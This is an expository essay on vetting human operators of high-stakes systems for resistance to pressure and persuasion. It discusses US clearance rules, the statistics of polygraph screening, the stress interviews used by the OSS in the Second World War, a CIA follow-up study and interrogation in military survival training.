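# Vetting human operators of high-stakes systems for resistance to pressure and persuasion

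## What vetting tries to establish and how its success is measured

Vetting means checking people before and during a sensitive job. Governments use it mainly to decide who may see secrets, and organisations that run dangerous systems use much the same checks to decide who may work at the controls. An operator here is anyone whose action or approval a high-stakes system needs, such as a launch officer, a reactor operator, or an engineer with access to an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). The checks include records, interviews, tests, medical review and continued observation on the job.

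An operator can pass checks of loyalty, health and skill and still do the wrong thing under pressure or persuasion. If a caller who sounds like the plant director demands that a reactor operator turn off a safety system within two minutes, some operators who passed those checks would refuse and some would comply, and it isn't clear that those who comply would have worse files. Pressure works through fear, authority, fatigue, urgency or the threat of loss, while persuasion works through argument, flattery, trust or deception, without a threat. Resistance means keeping to the correct action when someone uses either to change it, while still responding to good reasons and valid orders. An operator who refuses everything is useless and, in a real emergency, dangerous.

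### Trustworthiness, stability and resistance

Vetting often treats three properties as one. Trustworthiness concerns whether a person will choose to do harm, for example for money or for another government. Stability concerns whether the person can function day after day without illness, drink or exhaustion impairing their judgment. Resistance concerns how the person responds when someone else pressures or persuades them. A person can easily have some of these properties without the others. A committed foreign agent may be stable and hard to pressure, which is part of what makes such an agent dangerous. A devoted and healthy employee may immediately open the door to a stranger who mentions where the employee's children go to school.

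The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) writes the rules US agencies use to grant security clearances, which allow people to see classified information. Under its current rules, *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), the adjudicators who decide each case weigh stability, trustworthiness, reliability, discretion, character, honesty and judgment. The list does not include resistance to pressure and persuasion.

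Pressure comes up often elsewhere in the directive, but mostly as leverage. Relatives abroad, risky sexual behaviour and embarrassing secrets count against a candidate partly because a hostile party could exploit them. An adjudicator can set the concern aside once the leverage is gone, for instance when old behaviour could no longer be used for blackmail. This is a reasonable way to assess how easily someone could start pressuring a candidate, but it gives an employer very little information about how the candidate would respond.

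The treatment of past crimes shows how vetting for trustworthiness differs from vetting for resistance to pressure. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, lists facts that can soften a criminal record, including that somebody coerced or pressured the applicant into the act. That is a fair excuse when judging trustworthiness, because the applicant did not freely choose the crime, but it is also evidence of weak resistance, because the applicant gave way to pressure.

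ODNI concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. Resistance to pressure is surely even harder to assess, because disloyal acts at least leave traces in a file, whereas someone who has never been pressured has no record of either resisting or giving in.

### The steps of vetting

US federal vetting follows a fairly typical order. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes that order for applicants, whose vetting begins once an agency has made a conditional job offer.

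The applicant first fills in a questionnaire, which is longer and more detailed for riskier posts. Investigators use the answers to judge trustworthiness, considering both the facts reported and the applicant's candour. They check candour by comparing the answers with other evidence, and can treat a lie as a reason for refusal.

The agency then checks credit, identity, citizenship and law-enforcement databases, and may let the applicant start work on an interim clearance before the full investigation ends. These records help the agency judge whether the applicant is trustworthy and whether debts could give someone leverage over them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts more than 95 percent of US background investigations. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it now uses AI to make many small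 decisions and pass the results up to a human. This makes the checks faster but doesn't change what they assess, since the records are the same.

An investigator interviews the applicant about discrepancies and omissions, and may also speak to references. The investigator is again mainly assessing trustworthiness, but may learn something about stability if a former colleague mentions drinking or erratic behaviour. An interview can be uncomfortable, but the investigator wants true answers, and an honest applicant has no reason to resist giving them.

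Some agencies then require a medical or psychological examination, and some require a polygraph test. Of these steps, the medical and psychological review bears most directly on stability. Under ODNI's rules, a qualified mental health professional should give an opinion, including a prognosis, when a condition might impair judgment or reliability. The rules also prohibit adjudicators from drawing a negative inference merely because someone has had counselling.

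An adjudicator then makes the decision by weighing favourable and unfavourable facts about the "whole person", and any doubt goes against the applicant. The potential for pressure or coercion is one of nine factors considered, along with others such as the person's age at the time of the conduct and how recent it was. The result is a single yes or no that combines what the earlier steps found about trustworthiness and stability with the little they found about resistance to pressure and persuasion.

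Continuous evaluation means continuing to check people after they are hired, through supervisors, colleagues, medical staff and records. The US programme for certifying people who handle nuclear weapons also depends on it. The federal government calls its version continuous vetting. Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five to ten years. Walsh and colleagues explain that an automated system now regularly searches seven categories of data, including foreign travel, credit and criminal activity, and that staff must report certain events in their own lives and worrying behaviour in others. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued jointly by ODNI and OPM, the government's personnel office, require agencies to evaluate each alert and to act immediately on one that suggests an imminent and serious threat. The data searches mostly help agencies judge trustworthiness,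 while colleagues' reports mostly help them judge stability.

Evidence of resistance can enter the file in only one way. ODNI counts it in a person's favour if they promptly reported contacts, requests or threats from foreign persons or organisations, as agency rules require. Someone who has done that has faced real pressure and handled it properly. Few candidates will have had the occasion, and none of the standard steps creates one. To create one, an employer would need a situational test, a staged task under conditions resembling those of the job.

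### Measuring whether a check works

A check is useful if its result predicts how people later behave. The behaviour it is meant to predict, together with the measure used for it, is the criterion. Choosing a criterion is hard. For example, a power company might give applicants a questionnaire to find people who will follow procedure in an emergency. Emergencies are rare, so the company compares the questionnaire with supervisors' yearly ratings. If the two agree, the company learns that the questionnaire predicts ratings, but it learns nothing about conduct in emergencies unless the ratings track that too, which nobody has checked.

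The validity coefficient is the correlation between test score and criterion, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). If scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a coefficient of 0.3 means that about 60 of every 100 candidates in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on the job, compared with 50 if candidates were picked at random. At 0.5, the figure is about 67. Coefficients of this size can save a large employer money across thousands of hires, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one operator.

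Researchers usually cannot observe the coefficient they want, because of range restriction: the correlation weakens when they can follow up only the people who passed the screening. Basketball offers the familiar comparison. Height helps enormously, yet among professionals, nearly all of them tall, it predicts rather little. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let r be the true correlation among all applicants, and let u be the spread of test scores among those hired, divided by the spread among all who applied. The correlation among those hired is then

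r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If r is 0.5 and the employer hires the top fifth of scorers, u is about 0.47 and the correlation observed among those hired drops to about 0.26. A low correlation among serving operators may therefore mean that the test is poor, or that it is better than the correlation suggests. Data from serving staff alone are not enough to tell which.

A test with a yes-or-no outcome can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it rejects a sound person, such as an applicant who would have served honestly for thirty years. The agency will probably never find out, since the applicant goes to work somewhere else. A false negative occurs when the test passes an unsound person, such as an applicant who later sells secrets, and the agency finds out only if it catches the seller. Employers therefore see a small and biased sample of their own mistakes.

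The expected number of each kind of error depends on the base rate, which is the share of people in a group who have the trait or behaviour the test is meant to detect. If 2 applicants in 100 would take a bribe, the base rate is 2 percent. People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a test, but in security screening it usually matters more than the quality of the test.

### The polygraph and 10 spies in 10,000

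The best-known demonstration comes from a National Academies review of the polygraph, or lie detector, which the US Department of Energy was using on staff at its nuclear laboratories. According to an appendix to the review, an examiner places two tubes around the subject's chest and abdomen to measure breathing, plates on two fingers to measure the skin's electrical activity, and a cuff on the arm to measure blood pressure. The examiner then asks questions such as whether the subject has committed sabotage against the United States, and infers from charts of these measurements whether the answers are true.

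The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a hypothetical case in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if one liar and one truth-teller are picked at random, the liar's chart will look more deceptive 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The committee that wrote the report considered 0.90 better than any real polygraph screening could be expected to achieve. An examiner must also decide how suspicious a chart has to look before the subject fails, so the committee calculated results for a sensitive setting and a strict one.

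| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Loyal staff who fail for each spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |

With the sensitive setting, the agency catches most of the spies but flags 1,606 people, and the test cannot distinguish the spies among them from the loyal employees. With the strict setting, it flags few loyal employees but clears 8 of the 10 spies. The strict setting classifies over 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but the agency could get 99.9 percent right by passing everyone without a test.

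The arithmetic behind the table is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Write p for the base rate, s for the share of spies who fail and f for the share of loyal staff who fail. The probability that a person who fails is a spy is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

At the sensitive setting, the test flags 80 percent of guilty people (s = 0.8) and about 16 percent of innocent people (f = 0.16). If 1 in 1,000 of the people tested is guilty (p = 0.001), 0.5 percent of those flagged are guilty. With the same machine, examiner and threshold in a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty (p = 0.5), the figure is 83 percent. The National Research Council calculated that the number of false positives for each guilty person caught is about 1,000 times higher at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 2. Improving the test or changing the threshold affects that number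 much less.

The assumed rate of 1 spy in 1,000 is probably too high, which would make the test look better than it is. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and thought that the rate of major threats in US security agencies was almost certainly far below 1 percent, even allowing for many undetected ones.

The evidence is also weaker than the assumption of 0.90. The committee found 57 studies good enough to use. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner knows what to ask about, and only four came close to screening, by adding generic questions afterwards. On tests of this kind, with subjects who had no training in beating the machine, examiners distinguished lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because two people with the same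 minor slip on their conscience may understand a question such as "Have you ever revealed classified information?" differently and react differently. A determined spy can also learn countermeasures, since people can consciously alter every bodily signal the polygraph records.

The National Research Council found no federal agency with a clear and stable standard for judging whether its screening tests had been accurate. Officials sometimes judged the polygraph by its ability to detect major violations and sometimes by the admissions it drew out, however trivial. Screening before employment also requires inferring future behaviour, such as giving away secrets, from very different past behaviour, such as drug use. The council's committee looked for a stated theory connecting the two and found none.

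In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies". Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen whole populations, but they can normally follow a positive result with a more accurate test. No such second test exists for the polygraph, so if agencies used it at all, the committee wanted a failed test to trigger an investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee.

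Defenders of the polygraph can reply that detection is only part of its purpose. People who expect a test may decide against spying or against applying, and people confess while being tested. The council accepted that this was likely to have some value, and so many people are tested that the effect matters in practice. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, reported over 43,000 Defense Department examinations in one year, mostly for screening. It observed that many people who show a significant response will volunteer damaging information when the examiner asks them to explain it. But this benefit depends on what people believe about the machine, and the committee knew of no evidence that a real polygraph draws more confessions than a fake one that the subject believes is real. The benefit also fits poorly with detection, since a programme that fails very few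 people cannot be relied on to find more than a small share of the serious violators who don't confess. The committee worried most that officials would trust the test too much and relax other precautions because everyone had passed.

### US polygraph policy since the review

American agencies have kept the polygraph. Under ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), each agency head decides whether to use it in vetting. The basic examination covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, unreported foreign contacts and malicious misuse of government systems. An expanded version adds crime, drugs and lies on security forms. Examinees sign a consent form, but those who refuse without reasonable cause can lose their eligibility. ODNI's clearance rules also forbid adverse action based on an examiner's reading of the charts without other significant information, which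 is close to what the National Research Council had asked for. The topics in both versions concern what a person has done or hidden, not how they would act under a threat, so even a perfect polygraph would not measure resistance to pressure.

Scientific opinion has not shifted much since then. A former CIA officer wrote in Defense One (2025) that a 2004 review by the American Psychological Association and further assessments from 2019 agreed with the council. The lawyer Dan Meyer pointed out in a Federal News Network interview, *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), that courts generally do not admit polygraph results as evidence.

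Polygraph use has been growing anyway, largely to find the sources of leaks to the press. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it had begun testing employees for this purpose (NPR, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). By early September 2026 investigators had tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, the military staff at the Pentagon (Loving, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, 2026). Those tested in the leak inquiry included some of the country's highest-ranking military officials (CBS News, *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*).

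The polygraph is better suited to a leak hunt than to routine screening, because a leak hunt has a definite event to ask about and a short list of people who could have done it. If exactly one of 50 people were the leaker, the sensitive setting in the council's table would have an 80% chance of failing the leaker and would also fail about eight innocent colleagues, few enough for investigators to work through. Random testing lacks both advantages. The Washington Post (2025) obtained draft Pentagon plans for random polygraphs in the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which together have more than 5,000 personnel. Testing all of them once at the sensitive setting would fail about 800 innocent people.

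The Pentagon had also been preparing AI tools that estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that officials now say some of this AI is not part of their current overhaul of polygraph interviews. If 1 in 1,000 people screened were spies, any such tool would also need to be far more accurate than 0.90 for most of the people it flagged to be guilty.

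### When giving way is common

Giving way under strong pressure may be quite common, as experiments on obedience to harmful orders suggest, whereas spies are rare, so the polygraph table can't be applied directly to resistance. Suppose that half of 10,000 operators would give way to a particular threat and, generously, that a test of resistance had the same error rates as the sensitive polygraph. It would fail 4,000 of the 5,000 who would give way and 800 of the 5,000 who would hold out. A failed test would then be informative, because five in six of those who failed would be vulnerable to the threat.

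In screening for resistance to pressure, the main problem is the people who pass, whereas in screening for spies it is the many loyal employees who come under suspicion. Of the 5,200 operators who would pass, 1,000 would give way, nearly one in five. In the spy table, only 2 of the 8,394 employees who passed at the sensitive setting were spies, about 1 in 4,000, and that was mostly because spies were rare to begin with, not because of the test. An employer worried about pressure therefore has to decide how much a pass is worth and how much harm one operator who has passed can do alone.

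Yielding to pressure is easier to study than spying, however, because it is more common. Researchers cannot assemble enough spies to calculate a trustworthy validity coefficient, but they can expose a few hundred people to a staged threat, order or deception. Many will yield and many will refuse, and the researchers can then compare the two groups' earlier test scores. The results may not carry over if the staged pressure does not resemble real pressure closely enough.

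## How the United States screened wartime spies, 1943 to 1945

The US government tested real job candidates with this kind of staged pressure during the Second World War. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency that preceded the CIA, sent people abroad to spy, commit sabotage and write propaganda, some of them behind enemy lines. From the end of 1943, its psychologists and psychiatrists interrogated recruits in a basement, tried to coax secrets out of them upstairs, and later asked colleagues overseas how the recruits they had passed were performing. *Assessment of Men* (1948), the OSS Assessment Staff's account of the work, acknowledges that the follow-up proved little.

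### Stations S and W

In late 1943 the OSS was about a year old and was hiring quickly without professional screening, so its training schools had to cope with unsuitable recruits. An official from the London office had seen how the British Army chose officers, with candidates and examiners living together in the countryside during the tests, and suggested that the OSS do something similar. The agency's leaders heard the proposal in October, and the first candidates arrived about two weeks after the director gave the order.

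Groups of about eighteen candidates spent three days at Station S, a country estate forty minutes outside Washington. Each candidate used a false name and had to keep up an invented story about his home, work and past. He could drop the story only under "X conditions", when the staff had expressly told him he could speak truthfully. The programme included intelligence tests, a long interview about the candidate's life, an obstacle course, debates and outdoor group problems. In one exercise, each candidate had to direct helpers who irritated and insulted him. The staff also noted how candidates behaved after drinking. Staff members scored each trait from 0 to 5, then met to agree on final ratings and a recommendation.

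The OSS had so many candidates that it opened Station W in Washington in early 1944, with a one-day programme that used mostly the same procedures as Station S. About 43 percent of the candidates at S were meant for work behind enemy lines, compared with 15 percent at W. Most candidates at W were going to rear bases, and staff there assessed nearly all the women. Staff at the two stations assessed 5,391 recruits in total and did not recommend about a quarter of them.

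### The Stress Interview

On the first evening at Station S, each candidate went alone into a small room with a clock and a sheet of instructions. He was to imagine that a night watchman had caught him at 9 p.m. going through a file marked "SECRET" in a government office where he didn't work. He had twelve minutes to invent an innocent explanation. He had to answer every question, so "I don't remember" counted against him. He could not reveal his real occupation or where he lived.

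The candidate then went down to a dark basement room and sat on a hard chair with a spotlight shining in his face. Several staff members sat behind the light. The interrogator began quietly and sympathetically, which led many candidates to add details they hadn't planned. Then he sped up, jumped between topics, demanded exact dates and addresses, and shouted when he caught a contradiction. Sometimes he read back a telephone number with the digits rearranged, to see whether the candidate noticed. He might also get the candidate to agree that he was healthy, had no dependants, and was in neither the forces nor an essential industry, and then ask for his draft classification. Almost any answer would contradict something the candidate had just said. If the candidate smoked, crossed his legs or looked away from the light, the interrogator told him to stop.

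After ten minutes the interrogator told every candidate, however well they had done, that they had failed. The observers watched the candidate's reaction for about five seconds before sending them upstairs.

The observers then rated each candidate on emotional stability and security. Emotional stability meant control and poise, so they looked for sweating, stuttering, long silences, anger and tears. A candidate who joked, or who told the interrogator there was no need to shout, scored well. Security meant the ability to protect his identity and story, which the observers judged by how cautious, resourceful and convincing he had been.

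One strength of this test of resistance to pressure is that the correct action was clear to everyone, and the interrogator worked hard to make the candidate abandon it. The test was mild compared with the mock captivity that armed forces later used in survival training. The OSS Assessment Staff admitted that the setting was visibly artificial, that some candidates did not take it seriously, and that the resourceful ones among them often did well. Their success showed that they could act a part, which is useful to a spy, but not how they would behave when they were really afraid.

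### The Post-Stress Interview

The candidate went straight from the basement to a room on the third floor, where a friendly member of the staff offered him an easy chair and a cigarette. The staff believed agents most often give themselves away when they relax after a period of tension. The room also helped to mislead him, because he knew that the life-history interviews, in which candidates were allowed to tell the truth, took place in similar rooms.

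The interviewer asked how things had been going and waited for the candidate to bring up his failure. He sympathised, though not too much, and asked where the story had gone wrong. He might then remark that nobody could invent a complete story in twelve minutes, so the candidate must have borrowed from his own life, and ask which events he had used and how he had changed them. Many candidates gave themselves away here. The interviewer tried asking others about college, job interviews or lies they had told their parents as children, or invited them to suggest improvements to the test.

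If a candidate began to ask whether X conditions applied, the interviewer interrupted or said vaguely that things were the same as they had been downstairs. If the candidate insisted on an answer, the interviewer had to admit that X conditions did not apply, so a candidate could protect himself completely by continuing to ask.

More than half the candidates broke cover. The staff checked each confession against a form on which the candidate had earlier given the true facts, since a clever candidate might "confess" to another invented life. The interviewer ended by explaining the deception and reassuring the candidate, and rated security, emotional stability and motivation after the candidate had left. So many people broke cover that doing so cannot have been disqualifying in itself, and most candidates accepted it as a lesson.

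### Passing one interview and failing the other

The candidate faced pressure in the basement and persuasion upstairs. The correlation between the security ratings from the two meetings was only 0.05 across at least 230 candidates, enough to make a true correlation between these ratings much above 0.2 unlikely. If resistance were a single trait, a person who protected his story well in one meeting should usually have done so in the other. Each rating came from a single short meeting, so some of the disagreement must be noise. But even if half the variation in each rating were noise, removing it would raise the correlation to only about 0.1.

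A candidate could easily do well in one room and badly in the other. A hostile interrogator makes it obvious that the candidate has something to protect, and a quick-witted person who enjoys an argument may do very well against him. Upstairs, the same person may believe the test is over and be eager to explain why he failed it. Another candidate may sweat and stammer under the light but be discreet by habit, and ask about X conditions before saying anything about himself. Ratings of emotional stability in the two rooms agreed somewhat better, at 0.25, perhaps because a candidate who was badly upset in the basement was often still upset ten minutes later.

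An employer who had used only the Stress Interview would have learned almost nothing about who would confide in a sympathetic stranger. But the correlation of 0.05 does not prove that resistance to pressure and resistance to persuasion are unrelated in general. The basement observers were partly rating how good the invented story was, which mattered less in the interview upstairs. Everyone also had the hostile interview first, so the results cannot show whether relief made candidates careless or whether they would have confided just as much in a friendly listener on any other evening.

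The final ratings did not show this difference. The final security rating correlated 0.44 with the security rating from the Stress Interview and 0.48 with that from the Post-Stress Interview, so a candidate who did brilliantly in one and badly in the other could come out as average. A modern reanalysis of the final ratings of 133 candidates found three underlying factors, one of which combined security with emotional stability and social relations. The staff's own analysis of the same ratings had also grouped these traits, under the name "Adjustment". Both analyses used ratings that the assessors made after three days of observing and discussing the candidates, and neither used information about what the candidates did later. The traits could also have grouped together if the assessors tended to give men they liked high ratings on everything.

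The two interviews, though dramatic, also had less influence on decisions than the life-history interview. The final rating of emotional stability correlated between 0.89 and 0.94 with the opinion of the staff member who had conducted the life-history interview, compared with 0.46 for the Stress Interview and 0.36 for the Post-Stress Interview. The validity figures from overseas therefore mostly measure the staff's overall judgment of a person.

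### What colleagues overseas reported

The staff obtained usable reports on 1,187 of the assessed people who went abroad, using four methods. Staff psychologists travelled to the war zones and interviewed each person's commanding officer and, where possible, several associates. Commanders filled in a form when someone left for home. Other staff members interviewed people who had returned and were waiting for a new posting. Returning personnel also described colleagues they had known overseas, and the staff required at least three reasonably reliable informants before using a case.

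The table gives the correlation between the assessors' rating of a candidate's fitness for the job and each kind of report, with the number of people in brackets.

| Source of the report | Station S | Station W |
|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews overseas | 0.37 (88) | 0.53 (83) |
| Returning colleagues | 0.19 (93) | 0.21 (173) |
| Commanders' comments | 0.23 (64) | 0.15 (158) |
| Interviews before reassignment | 0.08 (53) | 0.30 (178) |

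Before calculating anything, the OSS Assessment Staff had expected the overseas interviews to be the best criterion, though they conceded that the high figures left them "all too humanly disposed" to believe it more firmly. A correlation of 0.37 means that about 62 of every 100 candidates in the top half at Station S would also be in the top half overseas. Because the sample had only 88 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.54. The correlation of 0.53 for Station W already includes a correction for range restriction.

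On these figures, one day of assessment predicted performance at least as well as three. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, and different people attended each station, but the longer programme showed no advantage. The staff's main explanation was that they knew too little about the jobs for detailed knowledge of a candidate to help much. They also suspected that the extra evidence about candidates' inner conflicts had confused them.

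Many people also ended up in jobs for which nobody had assessed them. In an example the staff gave, they might pass a scriptwriter for radio work in London, and the OSS might then send him to France to broadcast under shellfire. If he broke down there, that counted as the staff's mistake even if their report had warned that he would not stand up to fire. Among people from Station S who did the job they had been assessed for, the correlation between their assessments and returning colleagues' reports was 0.39 instead of 0.19, but there were only 31 of them.

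An employer may care more about how many of those who passed turned out badly than about correlations. In the overseas interviews, superiors and colleagues judged 8.4 percent of the people from Station S (30 of 359) and 6.0 percent of those from Station W unsatisfactory. The staff thought the true figure for S was closer to 10 percent, because some people failed after the interviews. Among the later S classes, the only ones with a proper job rating, the figure was 14.8 percent. "Unsatisfactory" could mean that someone lacked technical skill, shirked or annoyed everyone, so none of these percentages measures how often people gave way under pressure.

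The results for emotional stability are more relevant to resistance to pressure, and they are worse. Comparing the assessors' ratings of this trait at the two stations with three kinds of later report gave six correlations. Their median was 0.08, and two were negative. The median for intelligence was 0.32. The staff had designed the three days at Station S largely to test traits such as emotional stability, yet the ratings of it from Station S were no more accurate than those from Station W. Errors in the reports may partly explain these results, because informants occasionally called a man stable when they meant that he was a good drinking companion.

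The follow-up produced no result for security because the forms used overseas had no heading for it. Nobody could check whether people who kept their cover at Station S also kept it in the field. The follow-up also did not test whether either interview predicted resistance. The closest it came was a comparison of three agents who were good at observing enemy forces with three who were bad at it. The good observers' Stress Interview scores for intelligence averaged 3.0, and the bad observers' averaged 2.7.

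Records of psychiatric breakdown suggest that screening may well have helped, but the evidence is weak. The agency's medical branch recorded 52 breakdowns among roughly 20,000 people who served in the OSS, or 0.26 percent. At that rate, about 6 of the 2,372 people assessed at Station S and 8 of the 3,071 assessed at Station W would have broken down. The records show 2 and 7. The staff had failed one of these people at each station, and had passed the other Station S case only with a strong warning. The comparison favors the stations because their totals include rejected candidates, most of whom left the OSS and could no longer appear in its medical records. People assessed in 1944 or 1945 also had less time in which to break down than those who had joined earlier.

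### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

The OSS Assessment Staff wrote of their whole evaluation that "the final verdict is a question mark". They could not tell whether their predictions or the reports from overseas were poor. The four kinds of report were all supposed to show how well the same people had done, but they correlated with one another at only 0.46 to 0.59, so no assessor could be expected to predict all four closely.

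There is a standard way to estimate how much an unreliable criterion has lowered a correlation. Suppose that a report from overseas, A, consists of the person's true performance, T, plus random error. Let R be the reliability of the report, meaning the share of the variation in A that comes from T. If the error has nothing to do with the assessment, X, then

r(X, A) = r(X, T) × √R, so r(X, T) = r(X, A) / √R.

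We can't observe R directly. But if two kinds of report measure the same performance, are equally reliable and make independent errors, the correlation between them equals R. The overseas interviews correlated 0.46, 0.50 and 0.59 with the other three kinds of report, which averages about 0.52. For Station S, the corrected validity is then

0.37 / √0.52 ≈ 0.51.

A value of 0.46 would give a correlation of 0.55, and a value of 0.59 would give 0.48. The staff guessed that better follow-up would have given a similar typical correlation, about 0.5.

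Several of the correction's assumptions are doubtful here. The errors in the reports were not independent, because the staff who interviewed people before reassignment had usually read the commander's report first, and a person's reputation, deserved or not, could affect every report. These shared errors inflate R, which makes the correction too small. Errors shared with the original assessment are a more serious problem. The psychologists who went overseas belonged to the assessment staff, and if they admired the same kind of person as their colleagues at home, the 0.37 was already too high and the correction magnifies the error. Commanders and colleagues may also have disagreed because they saw different sides of a person's work, in which case there is no single "true performance" to recover.

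The same correction gives about 0.73 for Station W, which is hard to believe of a one-day assessment for jobs that the assessors could barely describe. If all four reports measured the same thing, there would be no reason to use only the one with the highest correlation. The average for Station S across the four, weighted by the number of people, is about 0.23, or roughly 0.32 after correction. The estimate of 0.5 therefore also depends on the overseas interviews having been better than the other reports, which is plausible, since harassed commanders filled in many of their forms in batches.

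However well the correction works, it estimates only how well the staff predicted general usefulness to the OSS, not how well they predicted resistance to pressure and persuasion.

### No unscreened comparison group

The published figures do not show how many failures screening prevented. To work that out, the OSS would have needed the failure rate among similar people who had not been screened. If 10 percent of unscreened recruits would have failed, a failure rate of 8.4 percent would mean that screening prevented 16 failures for every 1,000 people sent abroad. If 20 percent would have failed, it would have prevented 116.

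The staff regretted not collecting reports on the people who went overseas before assessment began. Those reports would still have made an imperfect comparison, because the OSS was recruiting for different work by 1944, and failure depended heavily on the work. In an early check in Europe, four of six branches had no unsatisfactory people, while one had 14 percent. A better experiment would have sent some rejected candidates overseas without telling their commanders about the rejection. The staff thought this would have disproved several of psychology's "old wives' tales" about signs of weakness, but they could not justify the risk in wartime.

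Nobody found out how many of the rejected candidates were sound. One of them, a refugee from Europe, had once been questioned by the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, and had handled it so skilfully that they let him go. But the Stress Interview upset him badly. In the friendly interview afterwards he asked to leave the OSS. He lay awake that night, and the next morning he fainted during another test. The staff concluded that he was completely unfit to work under cover in Europe.

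The staff may have been right. Surviving one interrogation does not make a person able to survive another, and the first may have left him less able to bear it. If so, the mock interrogation revealed a weakness that his impressive record would have hidden. But he was one of the few candidates who had already survived the danger that the test imitated. Perhaps he could still control himself when his life depended on it, and broke down in a basement in Virginia because nothing there required him to stay in control. The staff sent him home, so there was no later conduct to compare with their judgment. His case shows that the same person can pass a real interrogation and fail a staged one, but not how often that happens or which result an employer should trust.

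The OSS Assessment Staff learned more about their mistakes with people they had passed. They compared their assessment reports on 36 people with detailed accounts from colleagues, and judged 24 reports essentially correct and 4 clear failures. The worst errors concerned four energetic, outgoing men who turned out to be ruthless and self-serving. One was court-martialled for looting and stealing. The staff admitted that they had mistaken signs of psychopathy for "superior emotional stability". This is a serious problem for any stress test, because a person who feels little fear or guilt may stay calm during the test and still be untrustworthy.

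Four of the eight candidates whom the staff had underrated had seemed emotionally unstable. One was a technician with a physical disability whom the staff had hesitated to send abroad. He did an adequate job, coped with bombing and kept the office cheerful with jokes about himself. However, a woman whose integrity and strong motivation had impressed the staff became, in a colleague's words, a "nervous wreck" under rocket attack and went home.

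### A CIA follow-up in 1969

Two CIA psychologists, Denelsky and McKee, later tested whether the agency's own assessments predicted performance abroad. Their paper, *Prediction of Job Performance from Assessment Reports* (1969), covered 32 men who had worked overseas for at least a year. Between one and nearly five years before the follow-up, other psychologists had assessed the men with tests and long interviews and written one or two pages on each.

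Seven psychologists read these old reports and sorted the men into five grades by how well they expected each man to do. They then sorted the supervisors' later fitness reports the same way, with the names removed. The supervisors had given every man one of only two overall grades, but the psychologists had to use all five of theirs each time, which spread the men out. The supervisors had not seen the assessments, so these could not have influenced their opinions.

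The combined predictions correlated 0.32 with the combined grades for actual performance. The psychologists expected 17 men to be average or better, and 12 were. They expected 15 to be below average, but 6 of those were average or better. With so few people, the result is fragile, and it is statistically significant only in a test that assumes the correlation cannot be negative. Denelsky and McKee argued that range restriction had probably lowered the correlation, because the agency had never hired the least promising applicants.

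The seven psychologists agreed closely about what each fitness report implied, and their combined grades had a reliability above 0.9. That figure measures how consistently they interpreted one supervisor's half-page, not whether a second supervisor would have written the same one, so putting it into the correction above would wrongly imply that the criterion was nearly perfect. The OSS data have the same problem. Staff members who read a set of colleagues' comments agreed well about the rating it deserved, but the colleagues themselves agreed only at 0.30 to 0.41.

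The psychologists also predicted whether the fitness reports would praise or criticise each man on particular points, such as judgment, maturity and accuracy. They beat the base rate for 16 of 21 criticisms, but for only 83 of 150 items of praise. If that difference is real, assessment may be more useful for spotting particular weaknesses than for certifying strength, and an employer who wants people who can resist pressure needs both. But the fitness reports routinely evaluated ordinary work, and a supervisor could write one without having seen the man threatened or deceived.

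## Stress in military survival training and special-forces selection

Military survival schools provide a record of how people behave while someone is threatening them, which the OSS and CIA follow-ups lacked. Armed forces send personnel who risk capture to these schools, where instructors hunt them across country, lock them in a mock prison camp and interrogate them. The American psychiatrist Charles Morgan and his colleagues have measured trainees' hormones, state of mind and memory during the training. In special-forces selection courses, candidates fill in questionnaires before weeks of hardship, and many drop out, so researchers can check whether the answers predicted who would finish.

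### The mock prison camp

The US Navy's course begins with four days in a classroom. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) describes the rest. Trainees spend four days evading capture and about 72 hours in the camp. Some twelve hours after arriving, each trainee goes alone into a lit room, where an instructor they have never met interrogates them for half an hour. The trainee must look the interrogator in the eye throughout while bending their knees to stay shorter. If a trainee does not seem to be answering or complying, the interrogator may slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. Trainees then go into isolation, and they get little food or sleep for roughly another day and a half.

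Researchers could hardly set up survival training themselves, but the navy already runs it. The trainees are healthy adults whom the armed forces have already screened, so illness is unlikely to explain much of the difference between them. They all go through much the same events, and the staff know who interrogated whom, so researchers can check the accuracy of each trainee's memory. Researchers can also take baseline measurements during the calm classroom days. Trainees are not applying for a job, so they have less reason than applicants to hide their distress. However, the earlier screening narrows the range of traits among trainees, and this range restriction will weaken any correlation between those traits and their conduct.

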